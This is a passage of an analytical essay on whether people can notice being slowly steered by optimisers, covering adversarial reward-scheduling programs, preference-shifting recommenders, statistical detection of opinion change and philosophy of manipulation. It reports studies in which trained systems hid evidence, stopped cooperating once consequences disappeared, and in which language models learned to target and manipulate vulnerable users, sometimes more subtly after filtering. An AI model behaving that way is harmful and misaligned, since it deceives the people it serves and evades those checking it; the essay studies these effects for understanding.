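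That advantage comes entirely from the squared term. If the chance of noticing is instead proportional to the size of the step, say 0.03*s*, halving the step halves the chance per step but doubles the number of steps, so the total chance barely changes. Smaller steps can even make noticing more likely, because each message might carry some risk however mild it is. Any story can make a reader wonder who chose it. The last column of the table adds a fixed risk of 1% per step to the original rule.

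| Steps | Chance of noticing a step is 0.01*s*² | Chance is 0.03*s* | Chance is 0.01*s*² plus 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps of 3 points | 39% unnoticed | 39% unnoticed | 35% unnoticed |
| 30 steps of 1 point | 74% | 40% | 55% |
| 60 steps of 0.5 points | 86% | 40% | 47% |

With the fixed risk, the operator does best with thirty steps of 1 point, and going slower makes discovery more likely. None of the experiments described so far measured how the chance of noticing a shift in one's opinion depends on the size of the shift, so there is no good basis for choosing between the columns.

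### A reader who looks further back

Another assumption of the model is that the reader compares each opinion only with the one just before it. Suppose she instead keeps her first rating and compares every new opinion with that. If her chance of noticing is 0.01 times the square of her distance from it, she will probably have noticed by the time she has moved 4.5 points in half-point steps, or 9 points in steps of 3. Small steps give her more chances to compare before she has moved far. Beyond 10 points she is certain to notice, so no step size lets the operator reach 30 points unnoticed. Real answers vary from week to week, which would make these comparisons less reliable and cause false alarms, but moving her slowly would still not hide the total distance.

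Someone who relies on memory falls between these two cases, because the baseline she remembers tends to shift with her present opinion. If she remembered a quarter of her movement, as the students in the spanking study did before any correction, a 30-point change would feel like 7.5 points. Under the same rule, she would then have a 56% chance of noticing a change from a single comparison at the end, whether she had moved in ten steps or sixty.

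*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models "reactive users", who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to keep their preferences from moving far from an innate baseline. The paper cites surveys in which people report making strategic choices about what they consume, and the theory that opinions drift back to a baseline once the influence weakens. But people can defend a baseline this way only if they know what it is, and those who have inferred theirs from their present tastes would be defending the wrong one.

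### Programs that learned to steer choices

The best experiments on optimised steering use a simple game in which a player chooses between two options 100 times and sometimes earns a small reward. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a competition to design the game's reward schedule. The designer has to make one option, the target, more popular, but must assign exactly 25 rewards to each. Players learn only whether the option they chose gave a reward.

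Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, had a program learn to do this in three stages:

1. They trained a small neural network on the choices of 484 people who had played the game without an adversary, until it could predict a player's next choice.
2. They trained a second program, the adversary, by reinforcement learning. It decided where to place the rewards, and scored a point whenever the simulated player chose the target.
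3. They set the trained adversary against 157 new people, while the first network kept track of each person's choices.

These people chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. The simulated players had chosen it 76.4% of the time.

Simulations showed how the adversary got around the rule about equal rewards. It rewarded the target until the player strongly preferred it, then placed rewards on the other option when the player was unlikely to choose that one. One simulated player tended to return to the target after an unrewarded try at the other option. The adversary placed a reward on the other option immediately after each such try, and the player missed it because they had just switched back.

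The paper describes these rewards as used up "without subjects noticing", but that means only that players didn't see what reward an option would have given had they chosen it. The researchers don't report asking players whether the game seemed rigged, and the adversary lost no points if a player became suspicious. It learned to hide the rewards because a player who found one might have switched options. This partly supports the selection argument, since concealment emerged from training without anyone asking for it. However, the adversary hid evidence in favour of the alternative, and nobody knows how well it hid the steering itself.

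In another of their experiments, an adversary trained to earn as much as possible played an investment game against 209 people. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest some with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary chose how much to return. It returned a lot at first, which encouraged people to invest, then sharply less, and nothing in the last round, when people could no longer respond by investing less. An optimiser that behaves well only to avoid the consequences of being found out may stop when those consequences disappear.

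The same method can also be used for better ends. An adversary trained to even out the two players' earnings narrowed the gap between them. The networks that modelled people had at most ten units each, which is tiny by present standards, so even in 2020 this kind of steering did not need a powerful AI system.

Influencing people's choices may not require machine learning. A rule written by hand won the dynamic part of Dan and Loewenstein's competition, in which a program could respond to each player's choices. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* that players chose the target 69.8% of the time. The rule, called RaCaS, rewarded every second choice of the target at first, then every third, every fourth and every fifth. If a player tried the other option, the pattern paused until they returned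 to the target. The rule placed most of the other option's rewards on turns when the target was also due to give one, or at the end of the game.

Players steered by RaCaS earned about 25 rewards each, no more than if they had chosen at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28, compared with 24.6 for the rest. The loss was only a few cents, but it shows that players were not choosing only to maximise their rewards.

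RaCaS was built around a pattern that players were meant to notice. Its designers write in *Behind RaCaS* that the idea came from colleagues who tested their earlier reward schedules and kept saying things like "I think I've figured out the logic." The designers concluded that people enjoy feeling that they understand a pattern. If that is why RaCaS worked, players noticed the pattern that steered them but not its purpose. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues have not yet tested this explanation, and they leave it to future research to ask players how much control they felt and whether they could reproduce the pattern.

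Engineers can also build in subtlety from the start. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* found that slight computer-generated changes to pictures affect how people classify them, though far less than they affect machines. The designers chose to keep the changes small, so the subtlety is not evidence of selection.

### Recommenders that change what people like

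Influencing a few clicks made for small payments is very different from changing someone's values. Research on recommender systems comes closer to that, but most of it uses simulated people. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, users' tastes shifted towards whatever would be more convenient to like, given what they expected the system to show them. The recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users towards tastes that made their choices more predictable, and one that considered only immediate engagement did so to a lesser degree.

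Neither recommender would have gained from concealing its influence, because the simulated users could not notice that their tastes were changing and would not have left if they had. In terms of the selection argument, *d* was zero. Carroll and colleagues point out that standard measures of engagement do not account for such changes, so a system that completely replaced a user's tastes would score well as long as the user stayed engaged. The simulation therefore shows how an optimiser could change people's tastes substantially without any pressure towards concealment.

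The researchers also trained a recommender that lost points for choices that users would have valued less with their original tastes, or with the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, but the value of users' choices, judged by their original tastes, rose from −0.08 to 6.21. In this artificial setting, a company would have given up about 30% of its engagement to avoid most of the shift.

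*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) extends the problem to AI systems in general. A reward function formally defines what counts as a good outcome, which here depends on what a person wants. If the system can change what the person wants, it can score well by making the person easier to satisfy. The paper compares eight ways of defining a system's goal, including some that rely on the person's wishes at different times. It finds that each may either permit undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be useful.

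The nearest thing to a test of the selection argument in language models is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, in which Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly. This made the manipulation harder to detect, but mainly for someone checking a sample of conversations. It doesn't show that the vulnerable users themselves would have found it harder to notice. The researchers also tried filtering out bad responses during training, which is much closer to the pressure the selection argument describes. This helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation.

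Models have improved a great deal since then, but there is still little evidence on real users. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had measured how much undesirable preference shift happens in practice. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a study of feedback between users and recommenders, describes obstacles that help explain why. Experiments on working platforms are usually short, and simulations depend on assumptions that may not hold for real people. Neither method is well suited to testing whether people notice a change that takes a year.

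### When hiding doesn't pay

An optimiser can lose influence by hiding its purpose, because what it has to leave out may be what persuades people. The stronger political warning about ChatGPT removed 28% of its persuasive effect. If *d* in the formula is 0.28 and everyone notices an open message, a hidden one does better only if it keeps more than 72% of the open one's strength. If 22% notice, roughly the share who reported bias in the persuasive book chatbot, the hidden message has to keep about 94%. These figures come from different experiments and serve only as an illustration, but they fit the book experiment, where the chatbot that hid its intent sold far fewer sponsored books. Because people often miss open influence, an optimiser may have little to gain by hiding it.

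Many optimisers need people to notice them. A supermarket that tests discounts wants shoppers to see the lower price, and a charity that tests appeals wants donors to know who is asking. Testing may make these messages easier to notice.

*Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) reports an experiment in which a recommender openly predicted whether a person would like or dislike each song. These predictions changed people's preferences, and "dislike" predictions had more effect when people trusted the system. Participants could tell an accurate system from an inaccurate one within about ten songs. When the system was right only 20% of the time, they tended to expect more from the songs it predicted they would dislike. A visible recommender may therefore have to be accurate before people will follow it, which would limit how far it can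 push them towards things they don't enjoy.

Whether open or hidden influence works better may depend on the decision. *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions* found that explicit recommendations affected people's political choices, while covert influence affected their choice of dating partners. The researchers tentatively suggest that people see politics as more objective than dating and so give an algorithm's advice more weight. If that is right, selecting for influence would lead a political optimiser to make open recommendations and a dating app to influence people covertly.

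Noticing doesn't always lead to resistance. *Resistance or compliance* observes that some people who receive algorithmic recommendations comply and others resist, for reasons that remain unclear. An interviewee in *Constructing intimacy in algorithm mediated online dating* had noticed that a dating app kept suggesting the same type of person, and had even liked different types to see whether the suggestions changed. Yet the interviewee still went along with the app's suggestions, saying, "I just chat with whoever the system recommends."

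A more basic doubt is whether there is much influence to hide. In *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, Dylan White (2024) objects to the common claim that online platforms control their users. He draws on Tim Hwang's argument that most targeted advertising doesn't work, because many clicks are accidental or fraudulent and most users hardly respond to advertisements. When advertisements don't influence people, those who report no influence are right, and there is no influence for selection to conceal.

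That is a good reason to doubt claims of control, but it applies less to slow changes in values. White himself thinks platforms may do harm by shaping what people care about. He builds on C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture, in which people replace their own rich values with a simpler version that an institution offers them. Someone who starts posting photographs for pleasure may come to care mostly about how many likes they get. They see the number every day and may still not notice when likes became their main reason for posting.

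### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of visible influence can be manipulation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argue that manipulation is hidden influence, in which the manipulator exploits weaknesses in how a person decides, and the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. Their account explains why manipulation seems worse than open pressure. Someone who is threatened knows what is happening and can at least decide how to respond, whereas a manipulated person believes the decision was entirely her own.

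Michael Klenk argues that manipulation is always careless, even when it isn't hidden. He means that a manipulator chooses a method because it works, without caring whether it helps the other person see good reasons for what they end up doing. This account includes open manipulation, such as guilt trips. It also fits optimisers unusually well, because an optimiser designed to select messages only by their results takes no account of whether those messages help people see good reasons.

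Klenk's account may cover too much. The health service that tests its reminder letters also chooses them by their results, and few people would call that manipulative. He could answer that the service is trying to tell patients something they have reason to know, and that testing only helps it do so. Whether the letters are manipulative then depends on why the service chose to test letters of that kind, which a patient can't learn from the letter.

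Suppose the operator of the woman's news feed put a notice at the top saying that it selects stories to increase support for the policy. If she read the notice and understood how the selection worked, the influence would no longer be hidden, so it would not be manipulation under the first account. It would still be manipulation under Klenk's, because the operator would be choosing stories exactly as before.

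## How a change can be found and dated from records

The woman could learn from a notice at the top of the feed what its operator wanted, but not whether the feed had changed her opinion. Introspection is a poor way to find out, because people tend to remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. Written ratings don't shift like this, so if she had kept them from the first week on, she could discover a change she never felt and say roughly when it happened.

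### What sixty ratings would show her

Suppose she wrote down a rating every week from week 1 to week 60, and that, as before, her answers scatter around the rising trend with a standard deviation of 10 points. Suppose also that the scatter in one week doesn't depend on the scatter in the week before.

She learns almost nothing by comparing neighbouring weeks. The two ratings differ by half a point on average, but each has a standard deviation of 10 points, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of 10 × √2, or about 14 points. Her rating falls from one week to the next almost 49% of the time, although her support is rising throughout.

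Averages are much more useful, because some of the scatter cancels out. Her first ten ratings average about 38 and her last ten about 63, a difference of 25 points. The standard error of this difference, which measures how far chance is likely to throw it off, is

*√(10²/10 + 10²/10) ≈ 4.5*

The difference is more than five times its standard error. If her opinion had not changed, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in ten million tries. A single rating from each end would be far weaker evidence, because the difference of about 30 points would have a standard error of 14.

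She would also need about 34 weekly ratings to have an 80% chance of detecting the trend with a standard statistical test. By then the trend would have reached 52, so she would already count as a supporter if the cutoff were 50.

To estimate when she crossed 50, she can fit a straight line through all sixty ratings and see where it reaches that value. Near the middle of the period, the height of the fitted line has a standard error of 10/√60, or about 1.3 points. The line takes 2.6 weeks to rise that much, so the standard error of the date is about 2.6 weeks. The 95% confidence interval is about five weeks either way, from about week 25 to week 35. A threshold other than 50 would give a different date.

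If a documentary had instead moved her from 35 to 65 in one evening, she could date the change much more precisely. The best-fitting date would be exactly right about six times in seven, and hardly ever more than a week out. If the jump were 10 points rather than 30, it would be exactly right only about 28% of the time.

Real records are less informative than this example because moods and news stories often last more than a week. If half of each week's departure from the trend carried over into the next, the gap between her first and last ten ratings would still be more than three times its standard error, but the date of the crossing would be uncertain by nearly nine weeks either way.

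### Raising an alarm as the ratings come in

She could also check for a change each week, without waiting until the end. The cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, is a change-point method that the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for industrial inspection. It keeps a running total of how far the measurements exceed a baseline:

*Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − b − k)*

Here *xₜ* is this week's rating, *b* is the baseline, and *k* is an allowance for scatter, usually half the shift the user wants to detect. The total starts at 0 and can't fall below it. When the total passes a threshold, *h*, the method raises an alarm.

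With a baseline of 35 and an allowance of 5, each rating above 40 adds the excess to the total. Suppose her weekly ratings are 38, 51, 49, 53 and 50. The total is then 0, 11, 20, 33 and 43, which passes the alarm threshold of 40 in the fifth week. Four high ratings in a row are unusual, even for someone whose answers scatter so much that no single one of these would stand out. The shift probably began just after the total was last at 0, between the first and second weeks.

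A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to catch a real change. The table shows this trade-off when the scatter is independent and bell-shaped and she knows the baseline exactly.

| Threshold | Average time to a false alarm if nothing changes | Average wait after a 10-point jump | Average wait after a 30-point jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 118 weeks | 6.4 weeks | 1.8 weeks |
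| 40 | 336 weeks | 8.4 weeks | 2.2 weeks |
| 50 | 930 weeks | 10.4 weeks | 2.6 weeks |

The right threshold depends on what she would do about an alarm. If she would only reread her old ratings, she could accept a false alarm every two years. If she would cancel her subscription and accuse the operator, she should wait for stronger evidence.

With a threshold of 40, the method has an even chance of raising an alarm about the feed's slow trend by about week 18. The trend has reached 44 by then, so she still counts as an opponent if the line is drawn at 50. However, the method would usually date the start of the change weeks after the feed began to influence her, because the total tends to fall back to 0 until the trend passes 40 in week 10.

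It also needs a baseline. The average of her first ten ratings would have a standard error of about 3 points, and the feed would already have raised it by nearly 3. A person who starts keeping records only after becoming suspicious has no measurement of what she thought before.

### Reporting a change and taking it back

Some psychologists believe that people do something like this in their heads. In a 2014 experiment by Randy Gallistel and colleagues, people watched a computer draw coloured rings from a box and used a slider to estimate what share of the rings were one colour. The share sometimes changed without warning. People typically left the slider alone for many draws and then moved it a long way at once. They could also press a button to report that the box had changed, and they sometimes withdrew a report later.

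Gallistel's group explained this with a model that Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, call "if it ain't broke", after the saying. In this model, people don't adjust their estimate after every ring. They keep it until the evidence against it passes a threshold. If *q* is the current estimate and *p* is the share actually seen in the last *n* rings since the latest change, the evidence is

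*n × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]*

Suppose someone's estimate is 30% and the threshold is 2. If half of the next ten rings are the colour in question, the evidence against the estimate is 0.87, so the person would keep the estimate. If half of the next forty are, the evidence is 3.5, so the person would reconsider it.

A person who reconsiders may reach one of three conclusions: the box has changed again, the box is the same but the estimate came from too few rings, or the last change they reported never happened. They reach the third conclusion, and withdraw the report, when the later rings fit the older estimate better.

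If people judged their own opinions in this way, they would date a change to when their doubts passed a threshold. That date would come after a sudden change, and they would have one even for a gradual change. Gallistel's group later found that people moved the slider in steps even when the share changed slowly and smoothly. A person's account might also depend on when somebody asks, since they might report a change in June and retract that report by September.

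Other researchers doubt that the steps reveal how people think. Psychonomic Society's *Probability estimation* describes how Forsgren and colleagues tried to repeat the work with a share that rose and fell smoothly over 200 or 500 draws. Their participants were less accurate than those in earlier studies, and some showed no steps. Strickland and colleagues explain that the steps may come from the design of the task, because leaving a slider alone takes less effort than moving it.

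People may also adapt to a change by using a simple rule that does not detect it. Norton, Acerbi and colleagues (2019), in *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability*, had people sort tilted ellipses into two categories, whose relative frequency changed every 80 to 120 trials. A running average that gave recent trials the most weight and was biased towards equal shares described people's behaviour about as well as a flexible model that detected change points.

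In all these experiments, people could see each ring or ellipse. The woman has no comparable evidence of her own opinion over time unless she keeps weekly ratings, which few people do. Most would have to rely on what they happened to write, answers they gave in a survey, or what somebody remembers.

### Old messages and repeated surveys

Unlike a memory, a diary entry or old message has a date, and the writer wrote it before she knew how her opinion would turn out. It may also contain her reasons, which a number does not. If the woman finds a message from week 3 in which she called the policy a disgrace, she has good evidence that she once opposed it, whatever she now remembers.

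Such evidence is harder to use for small changes, because "I'm not keen on it" has no fixed place on a scale from 0 to 100. She may also read it as closer to her present view than it was. To reduce this problem, she could copy out every passage she can find about the policy, remove the dates, shuffle the passages, and ask a stranger to rate each one without knowing which ought to sound more favourable. She could then put the dates back and look for a trend.

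Repeated surveys avoid the problem of interpretation by asking the same question each time. Lumley (2022), a statistician, writes that this is a much better way to detect changes than asking people whether their opinion has changed. He cites a poll in which 30% of people claimed that there was solid evidence of widespread fraud in the 2020 American election. It is hard to tell how many of them believed it and how many were following a party line, but the fact that the figure was about the same a year earlier is informative. The comparison depends on how closely the surveys match, however, and Lumley points out that the pollster had moved from telephone to online interviews, which makes it harder to compare results over time. He also notes that keeping an old question can mean giving up a better one.

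Much of the change in people's survey answers is short-lived, so a third interview can help show whether a change between the first two lasted.

### Asking people whether they have changed

Pollsters often skip the earlier survey and ask people directly whether something has changed their views. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) found nearly 200 such questions in American polls from 2017 and 2018. In one, a polling firm asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct against Roy Moore, a Republican candidate for the Senate, made them more or less likely to support him. Among 575 voters, 29% said more likely. Some commentators concluded that the allegations had won him votes.

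Graham and Coppock think that many of these voters chose "more likely" because it was the closest available answer to saying that they supported Moore anyway. This is response substitution, in which people use a question about one thing to express their opinion on another. If it is common, people asked how much their views have changed will partly report what their views are now.

The researchers tested this by letting some people state how strongly they supported a candidate or policy before asking whether a piece of information had changed their view. The share who reported any change was 10 percentage points lower among these people, presumably because they had less need to use the second question to make their position known.

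As an alternative, Graham and Coppock proposed two questions, the first about what a person thinks now and the second about what the person would think without the information. In their notation, the effect of the information on person *i* is

*τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)*

where *Yᵢ(1)* is the person's attitude with the information and *Yᵢ(0)* is the attitude the same person would have had without it. This is the comparison that defines being moved. Nobody can observe both attitudes in the same person, so the second question asks for a guess.

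To check the guesses, the researchers compared them with randomised experiments. In one, they described a little-known Republican state legislator and told only some people that a colleague had accused him of sexual harassment, which he denied. The table shows the accusation's effect on support for him, on a seven-point scale, and the answers people gave.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
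| Asked directly, most common answer | "Less likely" to support him (87%) | "No change" (57%) |
| Effect according to people's guesses | −0.49 | −1.07 |
| Effect in the randomised experiment | 0.02 | −2.01 |

The direct answers were almost the reverse of the truth. Democrats hardly changed, probably because few would have supported him anyway, while Republicans turned against him but mostly said they hadn't. The guesses were closer, though they still overstated the Democrats' change and understated the Republicans'.

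Answers to the direct question had the opposite direction to the experimental result in 12 of 20 comparisons, covering ten pieces of information and two parties, which is no better than tossing a coin. The guesses had the wrong direction in 3. *Errata*, a later note of corrections, adds that in two of those three, neither the guess nor the experimental result was distinguishable from zero. These counts are somewhat rough because several of the real effects were small enough that chance could decide their direction. The first study, which supplied eight of the ten pieces of information, had only 417 participants spread across several groups.

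The guesses are less useful for looking back on a long influence than these results suggest. Half the people who made them had given their real opinion before they saw the information, so they had to guess only how it would affect them. Someone who has already read sixty weeks of stories has to guess what they would think if they had not read them. Graham and Coppock also tried their two questions on news that people had probably heard already. The answers were plausible, but there was no experiment to check them against. They describe the method as a measure of what people believe about an effect. People's guesses differed reliably from the truth in 30% of the checks.

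The wording of the question also matters. An example in *counterfactual format*, a short explanation on Coppock's website, asks people how confident they are in some vaccines and then how they would have answered before an announcement that use of the vaccines would pause. The second question asks about their baseline rather than what they would think now without the announcement. The two are close when the announcement was a few days ago, because people's views would probably not have changed much without it. Over sixty weeks, they can differ greatly. The woman would also have to reconstruct her old opinion, which introduces errors.

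### Remembered and measured changes in personality

Personality studies have compared people's sense of having changed with repeated measurements over much longer periods. In *Do people know how their personality has changed?* (2005), Robins and colleagues gave 290 students a personality test when they entered college and again four years later. The test measured the Big Five, a standard set of broad traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness. The students also rated how much they thought they had changed on each trait. Most thought they had changed substantially, and their impressions corresponded somewhat with the difference between their two sets of scores.

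People in middle age tend to see less change in themselves than young adults do. *Self-Perceptions of Stability and Change in Personality at Midlife* reports that 52.5% of 2,242 adults thought they had stayed the same over about six years, and only 9% thought they had changed a good deal. The difference between the age groups may arise because people assume that the young change and the middle-aged don't, or because young adults really change more, so it doesn't show that either group was relying on an assumption.

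Impressions of growth after hard times seem less accurate. *Character Growth Following Collective Life Events*, a study of character during the first wave of the Covid-19 pandemic, cites earlier research in which people's sense of having grown was only slightly related to the growth measured by tests before and after the event.

A weak relationship doesn't necessarily mean that people are bad judges, because measured change is itself unreliable. If a test has reliability *r* and scores on two occasions correlate at *c*, the reliability of the difference between them is roughly

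*(r − c) / (1 − c)*

If a test has a reliability of 0.85, which is good, and scores several years apart correlate at 0.70, the measured change has a reliability of only 0.5. Even if people knew exactly how much they had changed, their answers would correlate with the measured change at no more than √0.5, or about 0.71. The modest agreement that Robins and colleagues found therefore partly reflects measurement error in the test.

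Friends and relatives can provide another check. In *Personality change*, Oltmanns, Jackson and Oltmanns (2020) collected reports from people and from others who knew them. They concluded that repeated tests and people's later impressions of change both had some validity, and that other people added a perspective of their own. *Four types of change and self‐other agreement on change in personality traits* reports that their study followed 1,630 older adults and found strong agreement over time between self-reports and other people's reports. The same review describes studies of roommates over 15 weeks and newly married couples over two years, and finds the results too different to combine.

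People and their friends may agree on what they are like but not on how an event has changed them. In *Individual Differences in the Effects of Life Events on Personality Trait Change*, self-reports and friends' reports gave similar pictures of people's traits overall, but nearly all the effects of life events appeared in only one of the two. Either people and their friends notice different changes, or some of these effects were chance findings.

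A friend's report is most useful when it, too, was made at the time. If the woman's brother says today that she used to oppose the policy, he is relying on his memory, which his present views may bias. An e-mail he sent his wife a year ago, saying that his sister opposed the policy, would be a record from that time.

### From a change to its cause

Sixty ratings that rise from 35 to 65 are good evidence that the woman changed, but they would look the same if she had changed her mind because her rent rose. Dating a sudden change can help identify its cause, because few possible causes fall in any one week. If her ratings had jumped on the evening of the documentary, the documentary would be the likely cause. A change that takes sixty weeks coincides with everything else that happened in those weeks.

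To separate the feed's effect from other causes, she needs to know how much similar people's support changed without it. Suppose the operator shows other readers their stories in order of publication, and their average support rises by 12 points over the same period because of events in the news. If average support rose by 30 points among readers of the selected stories, the selection accounts for 18 of them. The subtraction works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the selection. If readers chose their own version of the feed, those who were already warming to the policy might have preferred the selected stories. Assigning the versions at random removes that problem.

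Because the effect accumulates, such an experiment could be small. A one-week study would need thousands of readers to detect half a point, but over sixty weeks the feed produces a difference of 25 points between the first ten ratings and the last ten. Suppose other events also push individual readers up or down, with a standard deviation of 15 points. With twenty readers in each group, the standard error of the difference between the groups would be about 5 points, so the effect would be clear, but only as a group average.

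She could also experiment on herself by reading the feed for thirty weeks and then stopping for thirty. Her rating should rise by half a point a week in the first period and level off in the second. She should use a coin or a random number to choose when to stop. Otherwise, she might stop when she was tired of politics, and her tiredness, rather than the break, might level off her opinion.

One person's ratings are too scattered for this to work well. She would have only about a 40% chance of telling a rise of half a point a week from no rise. A break after week 60 also tests only whether the feed is still affecting her. If it had already persuaded her as far as it could, her rating would stay at 65 with or without it, and she might wrongly conclude that it had never affected her. Random breaks are therefore most useful when many people take them and when they start before the influence has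 had its full effect.

### How a record can mislead

The same number on a scale can come to mean something different. In week 1, the woman might take 100 to mean the keenest supporter she has ever met. If the feed then shows her fanatics, she may rate the same opinion lower. If this took 15 points off her ratings by week 60, they would show only half of her real change. The experiments in which people called more dots blue as blue dots became rare suggest that she wouldn't notice the shift and that a warning wouldn't correct it. She could guard against it by also answering concrete questions each week, such as whether she would sign a petition for the policy or pay £50 a year towards it.

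People also choose what to write down. Someone who keeps a diary may mention politics only when something has made her angry. People also tend to adjust their messages to suit the recipient. If the woman used to argue about the policy with her brother and now discusses it mostly with friends who support it, her messages could become more favourable without any change in her opinion. Answering the same question every week avoids most of these problems, though it might make her think about the policy more.

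An optimiser may also shape the record without altering stored data. Suppose the feed offers the woman 20 stories for the policy and 20 against it in the first week, and she opens 5 of each. In the last week it offers 36 for and 4 against, and she opens 9 and 1. Her reading history has gone from 50% favourable to 90%, but she opened a quarter of each kind in both weeks. Her history reflects what the operator showed her as much as what she wanted. To learn her preferences from it, she would need to know what she was offered and didn't open, which few services show their users.

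The operator could also distort her ratings by choosing when to ask for them. If it asked after a random story in the first weeks and after a moving, favourable one later, her ratings would rise even if her settled opinion stayed the same. She would do better to write her rating on paper, on the same day each week, before she opens the feed.

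## What to believe after learning that one was moved

Suppose the woman kept her ratings on paper, compared them with those of similar readers, and now accepts that the feed moved her from 35 to 65. She still has to decide what to think of the policy. When she looks at it again in week 60, it seems right to her, but the feed helped form the opinion she is judging it by.

### Judging a change by the values it produced

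Her approval of the policy is weak evidence that the feed influenced her fairly, because she would approve just as much if it had manipulated her successfully as if it had informed her well. An observation favours one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. For the same reason, we can conclude little when most of the people who had kept their book in the book experiment still kept it after the debriefing. Regret would be more informative, because a successful manipulator would usually have left her with none.

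She might consult her earlier self instead, but that self's reaction probably wouldn't show whether good evidence had changed her mind. In week 0 she would have been dismayed to learn that she would end up supporting the policy, but probably just as dismayed if good evidence were going to persuade her, since few people expect their opponents to turn out to be right. Similarly, a man who despised therapy at twenty may be grateful at forty that a friend talked him into it. If people rejected every change of mind that their earlier selves would have disliked, they could learn only what they already wanted to believe.

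Derek Parfit described a harder case in 1984. A young Russian with socialist ideals will inherit a large estate in a few years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to consent, whatever he says later. In middle age, he asks for her consent to revoke it.

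Many people feel that she should keep her promise to the young man. But suppose he had planned to give the land to a cult and later changed his mind. Then it seems she should listen to the older man instead. If our sympathies shift like this, we are choosing between the two selves by asking whose values are better, and the woman can't take for granted that hers are.

### What the cause of a belief adds

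One response is to look at how the change came about. Philosophers have discussed this most thoroughly for beliefs, under the name of irrelevant influences, which are factors that affect what someone believes but have no bearing on whether the belief is true.

The standard example comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that people who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between statements true by their meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements true because of how the world is. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen concluded that he accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and that this was no reason to think it sound.

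It isn't obvious that Cohen had learned anything he needed to act on. The cause of a belief is often also a reason for it. In *You just believe that because*, Roger White (2010) gives the example of remembering that a friend's baby is named Owen, which both causes and supports his belief that the baby is a boy. When the cause isn't a reason, White thinks that learning about it adds little to what the person already knew, and is worrying only because it points to something else, such as disagreement. Cohen already knew that able philosophers at Harvard rejected the distinction. If that didn't make him less confident, it is hard to see why learning that his choice of university had influenced him should.

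Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, replies that the worry can arise even where nobody disagrees. A citizen who learns that a dictator has brainwashed the whole country should take no comfort in the lack of dissent. In her view, both disagreement and information about causes matter when they are evidence of one's own error. Silva (2018), in *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, also argues that learning where a belief came from can by itself weaken its justification.

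Vavova's main example is an invented experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly patients, and leave convinced that they do. Then the experimenters write to say that half the participants saw hidden images in the video that biased how they interpreted the data. Everyone in that half came to believe what the images suggested. The experimenters won't tell you which half you were in.

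You can't reasonably reply that, because pets do help and you believe they do, you were lucky enough to be in the other half. That reply relies on the judgement that the letter gives you reason to doubt. Vavova proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rest on the belief itself or on the evidence and arguments for it.

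Some invented numbers show how far the letter might move you. Suppose that before reading the data you thought it 50% likely that pets help, and that the data convinced half of the unbiased participants. Suppose also that unbiased participants who were convinced were right 90% of the time, while the hidden images convinced everyone whatever the truth. For every 100 people in each half, 100 biased and 50 unbiased people left convinced. Since you left convinced, the chance that you were in the biased half is two in three, and your confidence should be

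*(1/3 × 90%) + (2/3 × 50%) ≈ 63%*

Your conviction is therefore some evidence that the experimenters biased you. Similarly, the woman's contentment with her new view could be evidence that the feed manipulated her, if manipulated readers end up contented more often than well-informed ones.

### When a possible influence becomes a probable one

Vavova's principle doesn't require people to prove their beliefs are sound. She considers a stricter rule, under which people must revise a belief unless they have independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. White suspects that worries like Cohen's depend on such a rule, and he rejects it because it leads to scepticism about nearly everything. Nobody can show, without relying on any of their own beliefs, that they aren't a brain in a vat. He concludes that we must sometimes be allowed to endorse our own reasoning without independent support.

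Vavova accepts that the stricter rule fails but thinks her own avoids the problem, because it applies only when something makes an error probable, not merely possible. If a friend remarks over coffee that you might both be brains in vats, she argues, you have learned nothing new. But if the friend admits tossing a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in a vat, you have a reason to worry.

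The same distinction applies to the woman. Reading that news feeds can influence their readers gives her little reason to reconsider the policy, since she presumably knew that. An internal document showing that this feed's stories on the policy were selected to increase support for it does give her a reason, because she has then probably seen a distorted sample of the news.

She would have less reason to revise if the document showed that the operator's selection began the week after she stopped reading. Similarly, Vavova thinks Cohen would have had less reason to revise if he had known that the Harvard professors were charismatic and the Oxford ones dull. He could then have concluded, without relying on the disputed distinction, that Harvard students were more likely to have been unduly influenced. But he thought the two universities trained philosophers equally well. Vavova believes this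 probably did give him reason to revise, because one group had to be wrong and it could as easily have been his.

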